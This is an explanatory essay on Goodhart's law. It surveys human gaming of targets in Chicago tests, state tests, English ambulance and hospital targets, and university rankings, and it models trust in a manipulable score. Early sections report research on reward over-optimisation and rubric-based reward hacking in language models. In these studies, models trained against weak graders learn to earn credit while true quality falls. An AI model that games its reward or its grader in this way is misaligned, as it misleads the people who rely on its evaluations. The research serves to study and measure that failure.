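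The result about published tests describes the worst case, and it may not matter much in practice if abilities improve together. A model trained to solve published programming problems may also get better at unpublished ones. But the incentive to favour what is measured is quite general. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an AI system optimising a limited set of measured qualities must under-invest in those its evaluation omits.

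### Over-optimisation in language models

Machine learning researchers can rerun an experiment with a slightly better measure and see what changes, which nobody can do with the history of asylums and their cure rates. The best-known experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI.

To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Because this is slow and expensive, they use people's choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would choose and gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, using the score as a proxy for human preferences.

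Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far developers can optimize for such a proxy before it misleads them. Testing this with real people would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model chose between pairs of answers, and they used its choices to train proxy models of many sizes, from about half the size of the gold model to about 2,000 times smaller.

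The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the model so that it produces more answers that get high proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

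The gain in gold score depends on d, the distance between the model's original answers and its optimised ones (measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gain is d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. In the first formula, α is the rate of improvement near the start, and it has a similar role in the second. In both, β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. According to the first formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

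Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers. It still held when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results and a smaller decline. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make the decline worse, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

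Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would raise the gold score by less than expected but never lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. For example, longer answers might always be better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. This is an interpretation of the curves, because they did not separate the variants experimentally.

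Human judges might rate answers differently from the gold model, which belongs to the same family as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out answers that only look good to people, since it defines quality as the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so they warned against extending the curves to more capable systems.

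Later experiments found similar curves with other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a gold model more than ten times as large. They asked how much a developer gains from collecting more comparisons if it stops optimising at the best moment. The peak gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

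The best of n random draws from a normal distribution improves slowly as n grows, and Aouad and colleagues argue that training on preferences is much like picking the best of such draws. The preference comparisons limit how reliably a developer can tell good answers from lucky ones. Training the model further than the data can support doesn't improve its answers.

Many developers now have another model grade answers against a rubric, marking each criterion for a good answer as met or not. This seems less vague than a single score for quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with a weak grader and with a strong one, and had a panel of three leading models check the results. With the weak grader on medical questions, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score soon levelled off.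 All three panel models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the first check and 65% by the end.

On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical answers, the model trained with the weak grader peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end, but the panel unanimously rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria newly credited to it.

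A stronger grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, with a language model in place of the teacher. The judges were also AI models, however, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat them as a stronger reference than the grader but not as ground truth.

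In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also used medical questions, the independent score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. True quality doesn't always improve at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward climbed while the true reward stayed close to zero, and accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers became longer and looked more like a lawyer's work, with more citations and legal jargon.

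Quality can also keep rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising for it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related argument that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers rather than its average accuracy.

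This may help to explain some encouraging results from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of graders, then had three expensive models score the results. Training with one inexpensive grader produced, on average, 95% of the improvement from the best grader in each comparison. A grader's agreement with the expensive models did not reliably predict which grader would train the best model, although some very weak graders did real damage. But Plesner and colleagues also used rubrics to score the trained models, so they could detect a grader that misapplied the rubric but not the loss of a quality that the rubric never mentioned.

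### A model of trust

An observer's decision about how far to rely on a number connects Goodhart's law to Porter's history, but none of these experiments includes an observer who makes that decision. A small model can show the connection, using illustrative figures rather than data.

An official has to judge the quality of many schools and starts with no opinion about any of them. For each school she has a test score and the judgement of an expert, such as an inspector. The score equals the school's quality plus noise with a variance of 1. The expert's judgement equals the school's quality plus an error. If the official trusts the expert, she assumes this error has a variance of 1, or a typical size of 1 point. If she doesn't, she assumes a variance of 9, or a typical size of 3 points.

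The official combines the two sources and gives more weight to the more accurate one. The score gets weight w and the expert gets 1 − w. The best w is the expert's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. Without gaming, w is 0.5 if she trusts the expert and 0.9 if she does not.

Now suppose a school can add g points to its score by gaming, which raises the official's estimate by wg. Each additional point takes more effort than the last, and the total effort reduces the school's payoff by cg²/2. The school chooses g to maximize wg − cg²/2, so it games the score until the gain from one more small increase, w, equals the added effort, cg. This gives g = w/c. When the official relies more on the score, w is larger and every school games it more.

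Gaming makes her estimates less accurate because it is easier for some schools than for others, and she can't see those differences. If it were equally easy for all schools, each would add the same number of points, and she could work out that number and subtract it. Suppose that ease of gaming, 1/c, has a variance of 1 across schools and is unrelated to their quality. Gaming then raises the error variance of the score from 1 to 1 + w².

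The official's best weight on the score, w, depends on how accurate the score is, and that accuracy now depends on w. Only one value of w satisfies both conditions. If she trusts the expert, w must equal 1/(2 + w²), which gives about 0.45, and the score's error variance is about 1.21. If she distrusts the expert, w must equal 9/(10 + w²), which gives about 0.84, and the error variance is about 1.71. Distrusting the expert makes her rely more on the score, which leads the schools to game it more and makes it less accurate.

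Stakes enter the model as a number m that multiplies the school's reward, so the school maximises mwg − cg²/2. It then chooses g = mw/c, and the error variance of the score becomes 1 + m²w². The table compares ordinary stakes (m = 1) with triple stakes (m = 3). Its last column gives the error variance of the official's final estimate if she is right about the expert.

| Expert | Stakes | Weight on the score | Error variance of the score | Error variance of the final estimate |
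|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Ordinary | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| Distrusted | Ordinary | 0.84 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| Trusted | Triple | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Distrusted | Triple | 0.65 | 4.82 | 3.14 |

The score is less accurate when stakes are tripled and the expert is trusted than when stakes are ordinary and the expert is distrusted. Gaming can therefore become severe without distrust, so finding a lot of it does not show that distrust caused it. How much the observer relies on the number is a better clue to the cause. In the model, distrust makes her rely on it more, whereas higher stakes make her rely on it less because she knows schools have more reason to game it.

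Gaming does more damage to the official's final estimate when she distrusts the expert, because she has little besides the score to rely on. Without gaming, the estimate's error variance would be 0.50 with a trusted expert and 0.90 with a distrusted one. At ordinary stakes, gaming raises the first figure by about a tenth and the second by more than half, to 1.43. A gamed score can still be well worth having, since the error variance would be 9 if she listened only to an expert she was right to distrust.

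Her distrust may also be a mistake. If the official believes the expert's error variance is 9 when it is really 1, her final estimate has a true error variance of about 1.23, more than twice the 0.55 she would have achieved by trusting him.

The officials Porter describes often had to rely entirely on the number, which in this model means giving it a weight of 1. The error variance of the final estimate is then 2 at ordinary stakes but 10 at triple stakes, slightly worse than relying entirely on the distrusted expert. A strict rule can therefore protect an official from accusations of favouritism while producing worse decisions than favouritism would have.

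### Committing to rely on a score less

In this model, even an official who is free to choose the weight gives the score too much. She chooses 0.84 because it is the best response to the current amount of gaming, but how much schools game depends on the weight. If she could commit in advance to a weight of 0.80, schools would game less, and the error variance of her final estimate would fall from 1.43 to 1.41.

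The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, a decision-maker has one manipulable score and no expert, and people differ both in quality and in how readily they game the score. She can keep adjusting the weight she gives the score until it suits the data that people produce in response, but Frankel and Kartik showed that she would do better by committing to a lower weight. In their main numerical example, the best weight is 1 if nobody games the score, repeated adjustment settles at about 0.68, and the best committed weight is about 0.59.

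A slightly lower weight helps because it improves the data more than it worsens the decision-maker's use of them. At 0.68 she is already making the best use of the data she has, so a small step away from that weight barely worsens her decisions. The same step reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate in proportion to the step. As the step grows, the loss catches up with the gain, and ignoring the score altogether would waste useful information.

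Such a commitment is hard to keep. Once people respond to a weight of 0.59, the data are more accurate and the decision-maker would do better with 0.74. If people expect her to raise the weight, they will game as much as before. Competition makes the problem worse. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single college that underused admission test scores would make worse choices than its rivals without noticeably reducing the coaching that applicants receive. They suggest that admissions may become less accurate as competition between colleges increases.

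The benefit in the official's case is less than 2%, hardly enough to justify a fight over the rules. It can be much larger in other cases, particularly when the worst candidates are also the most inclined to game the score, as when sellers of shoddy goods buy fake reviews. But the decision-maker should give the score more weight, not less, if what people do to raise it is valuable enough. A college may value the persistence it takes to prepare for a test, and an employer may want the extra output that a strong incentive produces.

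The model of trust assumes that the official knows accurately how much schools differ in their ability to game, which real officials rarely do. It also assumes that the expert makes errors but has no favourites, and that schools cannot flatter or bribe him. If they could, relying on him more would cause other problems. Finally, the model treats trust as fixed, although a scandal over gamed scores might lead officials to distrust schools and inspectors even more and to demand further tests.

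Its most important simplification is that each school's quality never changes. Schools may take time from teaching to game the score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect, which harms pupils as well as making the official's estimates less accurate. But schools can also respond to pressure by teaching better, which raises the score honestly. How much they do of each depends on how hard each is for them, and finding that out requires studying real institutions.

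## What happened when schools, hospitals and universities were judged by numbers?

Outright cheating is the easiest kind of gaming to define but usually one of the hardest to catch. It was easier to catch in Chicago's public schools because they kept every pupil's answer to every question. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched these records for signs that teachers or other staff had tampered with the multiple-choice tests pupils took each May.

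When a teacher fills in correct answers on her pupils' tests, their scores jump, then fall back the next year because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. Their answer sheets also look odd. Half the class may give the same answers to six hard questions in a row, for instance, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Score swings and odd answers can each occur without cheating, and in most classes they were only weakly related. But among the classes with the strangest answers, scores jumped and fell back much more often than this weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt used the excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 4% to 5% of classes a year.

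In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method for detecting cheating. They picked the classes most likely to have cheated, along with several comparison groups. A few weeks after the official test, all of these classes took another one under close supervision. The suspected classes had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, about twice the city average of 14.3, but they scored 16.2 points lower on the retest. Classes with large gains but normal-looking answers, which suggested good teaching, kept all of their gains in reading and most of them in mathematics. This evidence is unusually direct because Jacob and Levitt had identified the suspected classes before the retest.

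The true rate of cheating is probably above 5%. To test their method, Jacob and Levitt altered some real answer sheets. When they corrected six answers for half the pupils in a class, the method caught fewer than 60% of the altered classes. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the pupils, it caught 4%. The method was also unlikely to detect a teacher who gave her pupils extra time.

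Until 1996 teachers and parents mostly used the scores to see how a child was getting on. The city then threatened to replace the staff of schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it made pupils in three grades repeat the year if they scored too low. It never carried out the threat against an elementary school in those years. Even so, in classes well below average, the threat raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the rule on repeating a year raised it by 0.65, both large increases given an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in classes well above average, which had little to fear from either policy. It was about 50% more common where teachers tested their own pupils, and much rarer in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers to cheat.

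Cheating on this scale hardly affects a city's average. Jacob and Levitt estimated that at most about 2% of classes cheated on any one test. If cheating raised each of those classes' scores by 16 points, Chicago's average would rise by about a third of a point. Responses that broke no rules probably mattered more. In a 2005 study, Jacob found that scores on the city's test had climbed sharply after 1996, but that younger pupils did no better on a state test with lower stakes. Teachers had also spent less time on science and social studies, which did not count towards the new penalties.

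### Gains that did not transfer

A second test can reveal score inflation even when nobody knows how it happened. Koretz and three colleagues used one in 1991, in an American school district that had switched from one commercial mathematics test to another. The average score of third-grade pupils fell by about half a school year in the year of the switch, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when teachers were preparing them for it. The teachers had evidently become good at preparing pupils for whichever test was in use.

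The usual second test for whole states is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of samples of pupils. It doesn't report results for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare for it. Fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's own test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to lift an average pupil above about 77% of the earlier group. The state's NAEP scores fell slightly over the same two years, and Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the gains on the state test were "bogus".

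Kentucky's later results show that a test without stakes for teachers also needs checking. Hoff and Manzo (1999) reported that by 1998 Kentucky was one of only three states whose NAEP reading scores had risen significantly above both their 1992 and 1994 levels, which suggested that its reforms might be working. But according to Lauress Wise, who reanalysed the results, the share of pupils excluded from the test rose from 3.9% in 1994 to 8.9% in 1998. The reported gain since 1994 was 5.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1. If the additional excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have cut the gain to just under 4 points, which is not statistically significant.

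Texas drew the most attention because politicians and the press had called its rising scores a miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading scores on the state test and NAEP between 1994 and 1998. Scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others, much as they did across the country. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, so Texas appeared to be closing a gap that had barely changed on NAEP.

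Part of the improvement in Texas was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, the state's NAEP gains clearly exceeded the national ones, although they were smaller than the gains on its own test. Another report from RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, had found that Texas did well on NAEP after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. The two reports can both be right, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as in direct conflict. Texas pupils could have done well for their backgrounds and still have improved much less than the state test indicated.

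Kentucky and Texas became famous for the size of their gains, so they may exaggerate the usual problem. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP, in reading and mathematics in two grades between 2009 and 2024. They left out the pandemic years and any state that had changed its test in the meantime. On average, scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations on the state tests and 0.014 on NAEP. From 2022 to 2024, when schools were supposed to be recovering from the pandemic, the state tests showed a gain of 0.050 and NAEP showed none.

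The average difference of about 0.05 standard deviations is modest, and smaller than the 0.08 that two older studies found. Score inflation may not explain all of it, because a state's test usually follows its syllabus more closely than NAEP does and may measure learning that NAEP misses. Reardon and colleagues leave the cause open. Even so, less than a quarter of the average gain that states reported appeared on NAEP, which nobody was preparing for.

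Some reforms did raise scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to test its pupils and penalise schools that fell short. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had such a system with states that had to introduce one. In 2011 they estimated that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but found no gain in reading. The pressure seems to have produced real learning in mathematics but little in reading.

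The results may be mixed partly because pressure helps only when effort is lacking. Ho and Polikoff (2025) point out in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that a low score alone can't show whether a school lacks commitment or lacks support. Higher stakes might help in the first case, but in the second the school needs more support.

### Law schools and Columbia University

Private American universities respond to magazine rankings because applicants, donors and employers read them, even though nobody can dismiss a university's staff for a fall in rank. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school deans, professors and administrators about the annual U.S. News & World Report rankings.

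The ranking used the median admission test score of each school's full-time first-year students. Some schools therefore admitted applicants with lower scores as part-time students, or let them transfer in after the first year, so that their scores wouldn't count. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. The ranking also counted the share of graduates with jobs, and some schools hired their own graduates for short periods. Careers offices spent more time tracing former students and less time advising current ones.

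The ranking also helped create the differences it was supposed to measure. A large share of each school's score came from a survey in which academics, lawyers and judges rated the reputation of nearly 200 schools, most of which they knew little about. Espeland and Sauder argued that many respondents relied on the previous ranking. A school that dropped a few places by chance could then lose good applicants, and its reputation would suffer the next year. Statistical noise could thus become a real difference in quality, which selection for luck cannot produce by itself.

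Espeland and Sauder relied mainly on interviews, so they could describe how schools gamed the ranking but not measure how much each tactic raised a school's rank. Firmer numbers exist for one university, Columbia, which shared second place in the magazine's ranking of national universities in 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, found this suspicious and compared the data behind the ranking with public records.

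Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used the university's online class directory to estimate in February 2022 that the figure was between 63% and 67%. He also found that Columbia's reported spending on teaching appeared to include the cost of treating patients at its medical centre. The university withheld its data from the next ranking while it investigated, and in September 2022 it admitted that some figures had been wrong. The new figure for small classes was 57.2%, lower than Thaddeus had estimated. The magazine used other data to rank Columbia 18th that month. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, without admitting wrongdoing.

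This does not prove that anyone at Columbia set out to deceive, because a university's class counts can end up far from the truth if an office makes every small decision about seminars, laboratories and individual tuition in the university's favour. The magazine published the figures for years without noticing the problem, which a tenured professor found using public records.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

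English ambulance services faced much harsher pressure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how British governments of the 2000s combined targets "with an element of terror". From 2001 the government rated each hospital organisation in England from zero to three stars, based mainly on a few key targets, and soon did the same for ambulance services. A minister called the first 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

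The main target for ambulance services was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only three services met this target in the year to March 2001, before the ratings covered ambulances. Four years later, 26 of 31 did. The ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and the number of services that reached 75% of those calls within eight minutes stayed at one throughout.

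Inspectors examined how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. Beyond the most common times, the numbers should decline fairly smoothly, because nothing about traffic or distance makes an ambulance much more likely to arrive after 7 minutes 50 seconds than after 8 minutes 10. But some services had recorded unusually many calls just under the eight-minute limit and unusually few just over it. The inspectors fitted a line to the calls between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict the number in the following minute, and usually found far fewer than predicted. Staff in around a third of services had "corrected" late arrivals by hand.

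Yet these corrections explain only a small part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the worst of them had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Services had also made changes that would get ambulances to patients sooner. One in Essex bought new vehicles and improved its staffing. In London, the share of the most urgent calls reached in time rose from 40% to 75.1%.

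The 6% estimate doesn't cover every kind of gaming. A service could also start the clock late or decide afterwards that a call had not been urgent, and neither trick would necessarily create a cluster of recorded times at eight minutes. Services differed fivefold in the share of emergency calls they classed as possibly life-threatening, a gap that differences between patients can hardly explain. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, some of them through these tricks. The inspectors had earlier found clear proof of reclassification only once, but reclassification is much harder to prove than an edited time.

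Eight minutes was a reasonable aim. Researchers in Scotland had estimated that if ambulances reached people with cardiac arrest in eight or even five minutes, 8% to 10% would survive to leave hospital, instead of 6%. But a patient's chances decline gradually, and under the target a crew that arrived one second late had failed even if it saved the patient. Some staff also alleged that services kept their ambulances in towns, where they could reach more people in time, at the expense of patients in the countryside.

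In 2017 NHS England replaced the eight-minute target with new standards based largely on average response times. An average gives a service some credit for every minute it saves, and no single cutoff makes a record worth editing. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath say in *Written evidence (AES0028)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, that the reform brought some improvement but that response times still dominate at the expense of quality and outcomes.

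A target cannot make up for a lack of ambulances, either. Between 2011–12 and 2015–16, calls to the ambulance service rose by 30%, while funding for urgent and emergency services rose by only 16%, according to the National Audit Office (2017). By the end of that period, crews reached 72.5% of the most serious calls within eight minutes. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025) reports that the service has consistently missed the newer targets since early 2021.

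### Waiting times in hospitals

In 2008 the economists Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues reported that England's system of waiting-time targets, public ratings and threats to managers' jobs had reduced the proportion of patients who waited a long time for planned treatment. They compared England with Scotland, which had targets but no public ratings or threats. In a further study in 2010 they looked for harm to less closely watched parts of hospitals' work and to patients' health when they went home, but found none. Many critics of the government's targets had expected hospitals to cut waiting times by neglecting everything else.

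Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied a target that required emergency departments in England to treat patients and either discharge or admit them within four hours. They used data from all 155 hospital organisations that had an emergency department. Waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006. Hospitals might have met the target by treating patients carelessly, or by moving them to a ward only to meet the deadline. Kelman and Friedman looked for the harms that critics had predicted and found no evidence of any of them.

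Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later studied the same four-hour target. Many patients leave English emergency departments just before the limit, a pile-up much like the one that exposed the ambulance services, and the economists used it to estimate what would have happened without the target. They concluded that the target had cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%, most likely because they received treatment sooner. It had also led doctors to admit more people, some of whom probably didn't need a hospital bed. A pile-up just inside a limit can therefore come from staff hurrying to help people in time, as well as from falsified records.

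The targets also did harm. In 2001 public auditors found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients. Bevan and Hamblin mention hospitals that kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of their coming indoors. At Bristol Eye Hospital, a target covered only new patients. The clinical director told a parliamentary committee that staff had delayed follow-up appointments to meet it and that at least 25 people had lost some of their sight as a result. A public inquiry into the serious neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital partly blamed managers' focus on targets and finances.

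These cases are compatible with the national studies, because a study of average outcomes across England can miss serious harm in one clinic, particularly if nobody routinely records what went wrong. But the cases can't show whether patients as a whole were better or worse off. The national studies are stronger evidence on that, and they favour the targets.

In 1989 New York State began a programme that published hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill their patients were. By 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted rate in the country. But surgeons could improve their figures by refusing patients who seemed sicker than the adjustment allowed for, and a study of surgical patients alone would miss the effect on those refused. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) therefore looked at all elderly people with heart attacks, including those who never had surgery. They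 found that outcomes got worse after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' results, especially for the sickest patients.

### Trust in Wales, targets in England

After 1999 the United Kingdom ran something close to an experiment on whether governments should trust public services or set them targets. New governments in Scotland and Wales took over schools and health services there. England published school league tables and hospital ratings and threatened poor performers. Wales stopped publishing its school league tables in 2001, and neither Wales nor Scotland publicly ranked its hospitals. Bevan and Hamblin say the Welsh and Scottish approach assumed that staff are "knights", who will improve their work once somebody shows them that it falls short.

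Wales set its ambulances the same eight-minute target as England, but without ratings or threats. It missed the target, lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and missed those too. Scotland also reached fewer than 60% of its most urgent calls in time, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06, while England averaged 75% from 2003. Hand-edited times cannot explain a gap that wide, though starting the clock late and reclassifying calls may have contributed more. Spending does not explain it either, since the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services and still performed worse. Waiting times for hospital treatment also fell dramatically in England but at first got longer in Wales and Scotland.

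Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared exam results in England and Wales before and after Wales gave up its school league tables. They used the change in English results to estimate how Welsh results would have changed if the tables had stayed. Their study, first published in 2010, found that Welsh pupils each scored almost two grades lower than expected in total across all their subjects in the national exams at 16. The loss was concentrated in schools with middling or poor results. Schools in the top quarter, which had the least to fear from league tables, showed no significant change.

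However, the English league tables reported these same exams at 16, so some of England's advantage may have come from inflated results. For example, English schools could enter pupils for vocational courses that counted as several ordinary subjects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's PISA tests of 15-year-olds are a better check, and Wales has scored below England in every round since 2006. But there is no comparable Welsh result from before 2001, so these scores can't show whether abolishing the tables made Welsh schools worse.

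Gwyn Bevan and Deborah Wilson reviewed the evidence on schools and hospitals in 2013 and concluded that "naming and shaming" had worked better than trust. An American experiment from 2003 supports their emphasis on reputation. Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared Wisconsin hospitals whose quality scores appeared in a widely distributed public report with others that received their scores privately or not at all. The hospitals in the public report did significantly more to improve. Patients did not move to better hospitals afterwards, and managers had not expected them to, but the managers were worried about their hospitals' reputations.

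Two countries are a very small sample. England and Wales differed in many other ways, and several policies changed at about the same time. The English ratings also combined public embarrassment with the threat of dismissal, and Bevan and Hamblin accept that nobody has separated the effects of the two. The countries also didn't choose their policies at random. The political scientist Christopher Hood suggests that the governments of Scotland and Wales knew the people who ran their services, because the elites in small countries overlap, while ministers in London dealt with hundreds of organisations at a distance. This fits Porter's view that numbers matter most among strangers, and it means the English policy might work less well, or do more damage, where officials and staff know each other.

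England relied more on numbers than Wales and had a good deal of gaming, but its patients also got faster ambulances and shorter waits. The Welsh government gave staff less reason to game the figures, but it also put too little pressure on a badly managed ambulance service. The comparison counts against the simple view that distrust leads to targets and targets make things worse.

### Why some targets did better than others

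The table compares the main cases on four points that affect how much a target can mislead.

| Case | Who recorded the result | How easily they could alter it | How close the proxy was to the construct | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago tests | School staff collected the answer sheets | Easily, with an eraser | Fairly close for basic skills | A supervised retest in 2002 |
| State tests in Texas | Teachers gave the test, the state marked it | With some difficulty | Fairly close, but the questions were predictable | NAEP |
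| English ambulances | The service's own control room | Easily, until inspectors looked | Very close for the most urgent calls | Analysis of recorded times, later audits |
| English emergency departments | Hospital staff | Fairly easily | Close | Records of deaths |
| University rankings | The university | Very easily | Distant | None until a professor made one |

The first two points mainly affect falsification. An outside marker would have stopped most of the cheating in Chicago, and Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary exam security could do the same at low cost. But the state marked the Texas tests, and gains on them were still several times larger than on NAEP. A teacher can coach pupils without access to their answer sheets, but she needs to know what the test will look like, which is why Koretz, in Education Week, counts predictability as a main cause of score inflation.

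Whether a target does any good seems to depend more on how close the proxy is to the construct. An ambulance manager who cares only about his rating will still buy vehicles and change shifts if that is what it takes to arrive within eight minutes, and patients will benefit. A dean who cares only about her law school's ranking can move scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which doesn't improve teaching. Even a close proxy leaves the temptation to falsify results, as the edited ambulance times show.

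An independent check is useful only if somebody acts on the findings. By 2003 inspectors could spot edited ambulance response times and had named Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders. Yet its control room staff changed nearly 600 response times for the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Bevan and Hamblin suspect that the government cared more about reported improvement than about what was actually happening.

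A good check can also make an inflated score useful again. NAEP tests so few pupils in each state, typically about 1,750 per subject and grade, that its two-year changes are often mostly noise. State tests cover almost everyone, so they are much more precise, though biased upwards. To estimate a state's NAEP change, reardon and colleagues start with the average NAEP change and add a little over a fifth of the difference between the state's gain on its own test and the average state-test gain. In the years they studied since 2015, the average two-year change was −0.008 standard deviations on NAEP and 0.041 on state tests. A state that reported a gain of 0.141, 0.10 above average, would have an estimated NAEP gain of about 0.014.

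This estimate has a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the state's actual NAEP result, so the inflated test is the better guide once it is properly discounted. But the discount is based on past differences between the two tests, so it works only while states keep inflating their scores about as much as before. If teachers in one state start coaching much harder than teachers elsewhere, the formula will count part of the extra inflation as progress until new NAEP results correct it.

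## Did AI research turn to benchmarks because trust was low?

The governments that set targets for schools and hospitals did so partly because they doubted the people who ran them. American speech recognition researchers faced similar doubts in the 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was ready to fund them again after a long break, but only if they all attempted the same task and let an outside body score the results. Much of today's benchmark culture goes back to this arrangement.

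The field's reputation had suffered since the 1960s, beginning with machine translation. A public demonstration in 1954 started a boom, which Church and Rau (1995) cite in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* as a warning against excessive optimism. The boom ended in 1966 with a report by ALPAC, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. The US government stopped funding machine translation after the report, according to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of the speech recognition pioneer. The committee had recommended basic research on language and computers instead.

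Pierce criticised speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea". He complained that people built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, so nobody learned anything from them, and he called such work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman, a linguist who once worked at Bell Laboratories, thinks the letter did even more damage than the report. Most American companies and universities left the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person.

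*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses archives and 45 interviews to reconstruct how the funding returned. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, wanted to see immediately what his spending achieved. He proposed a contest in which each group would test its system on recordings it had not used before. The group that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all the groups would have to share their methods.

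Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986 and held the first contest the following year. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied the test data and did the scoring. Only two systems took part. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed hand-written rules about language. The other, from the company BBN, was a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined.

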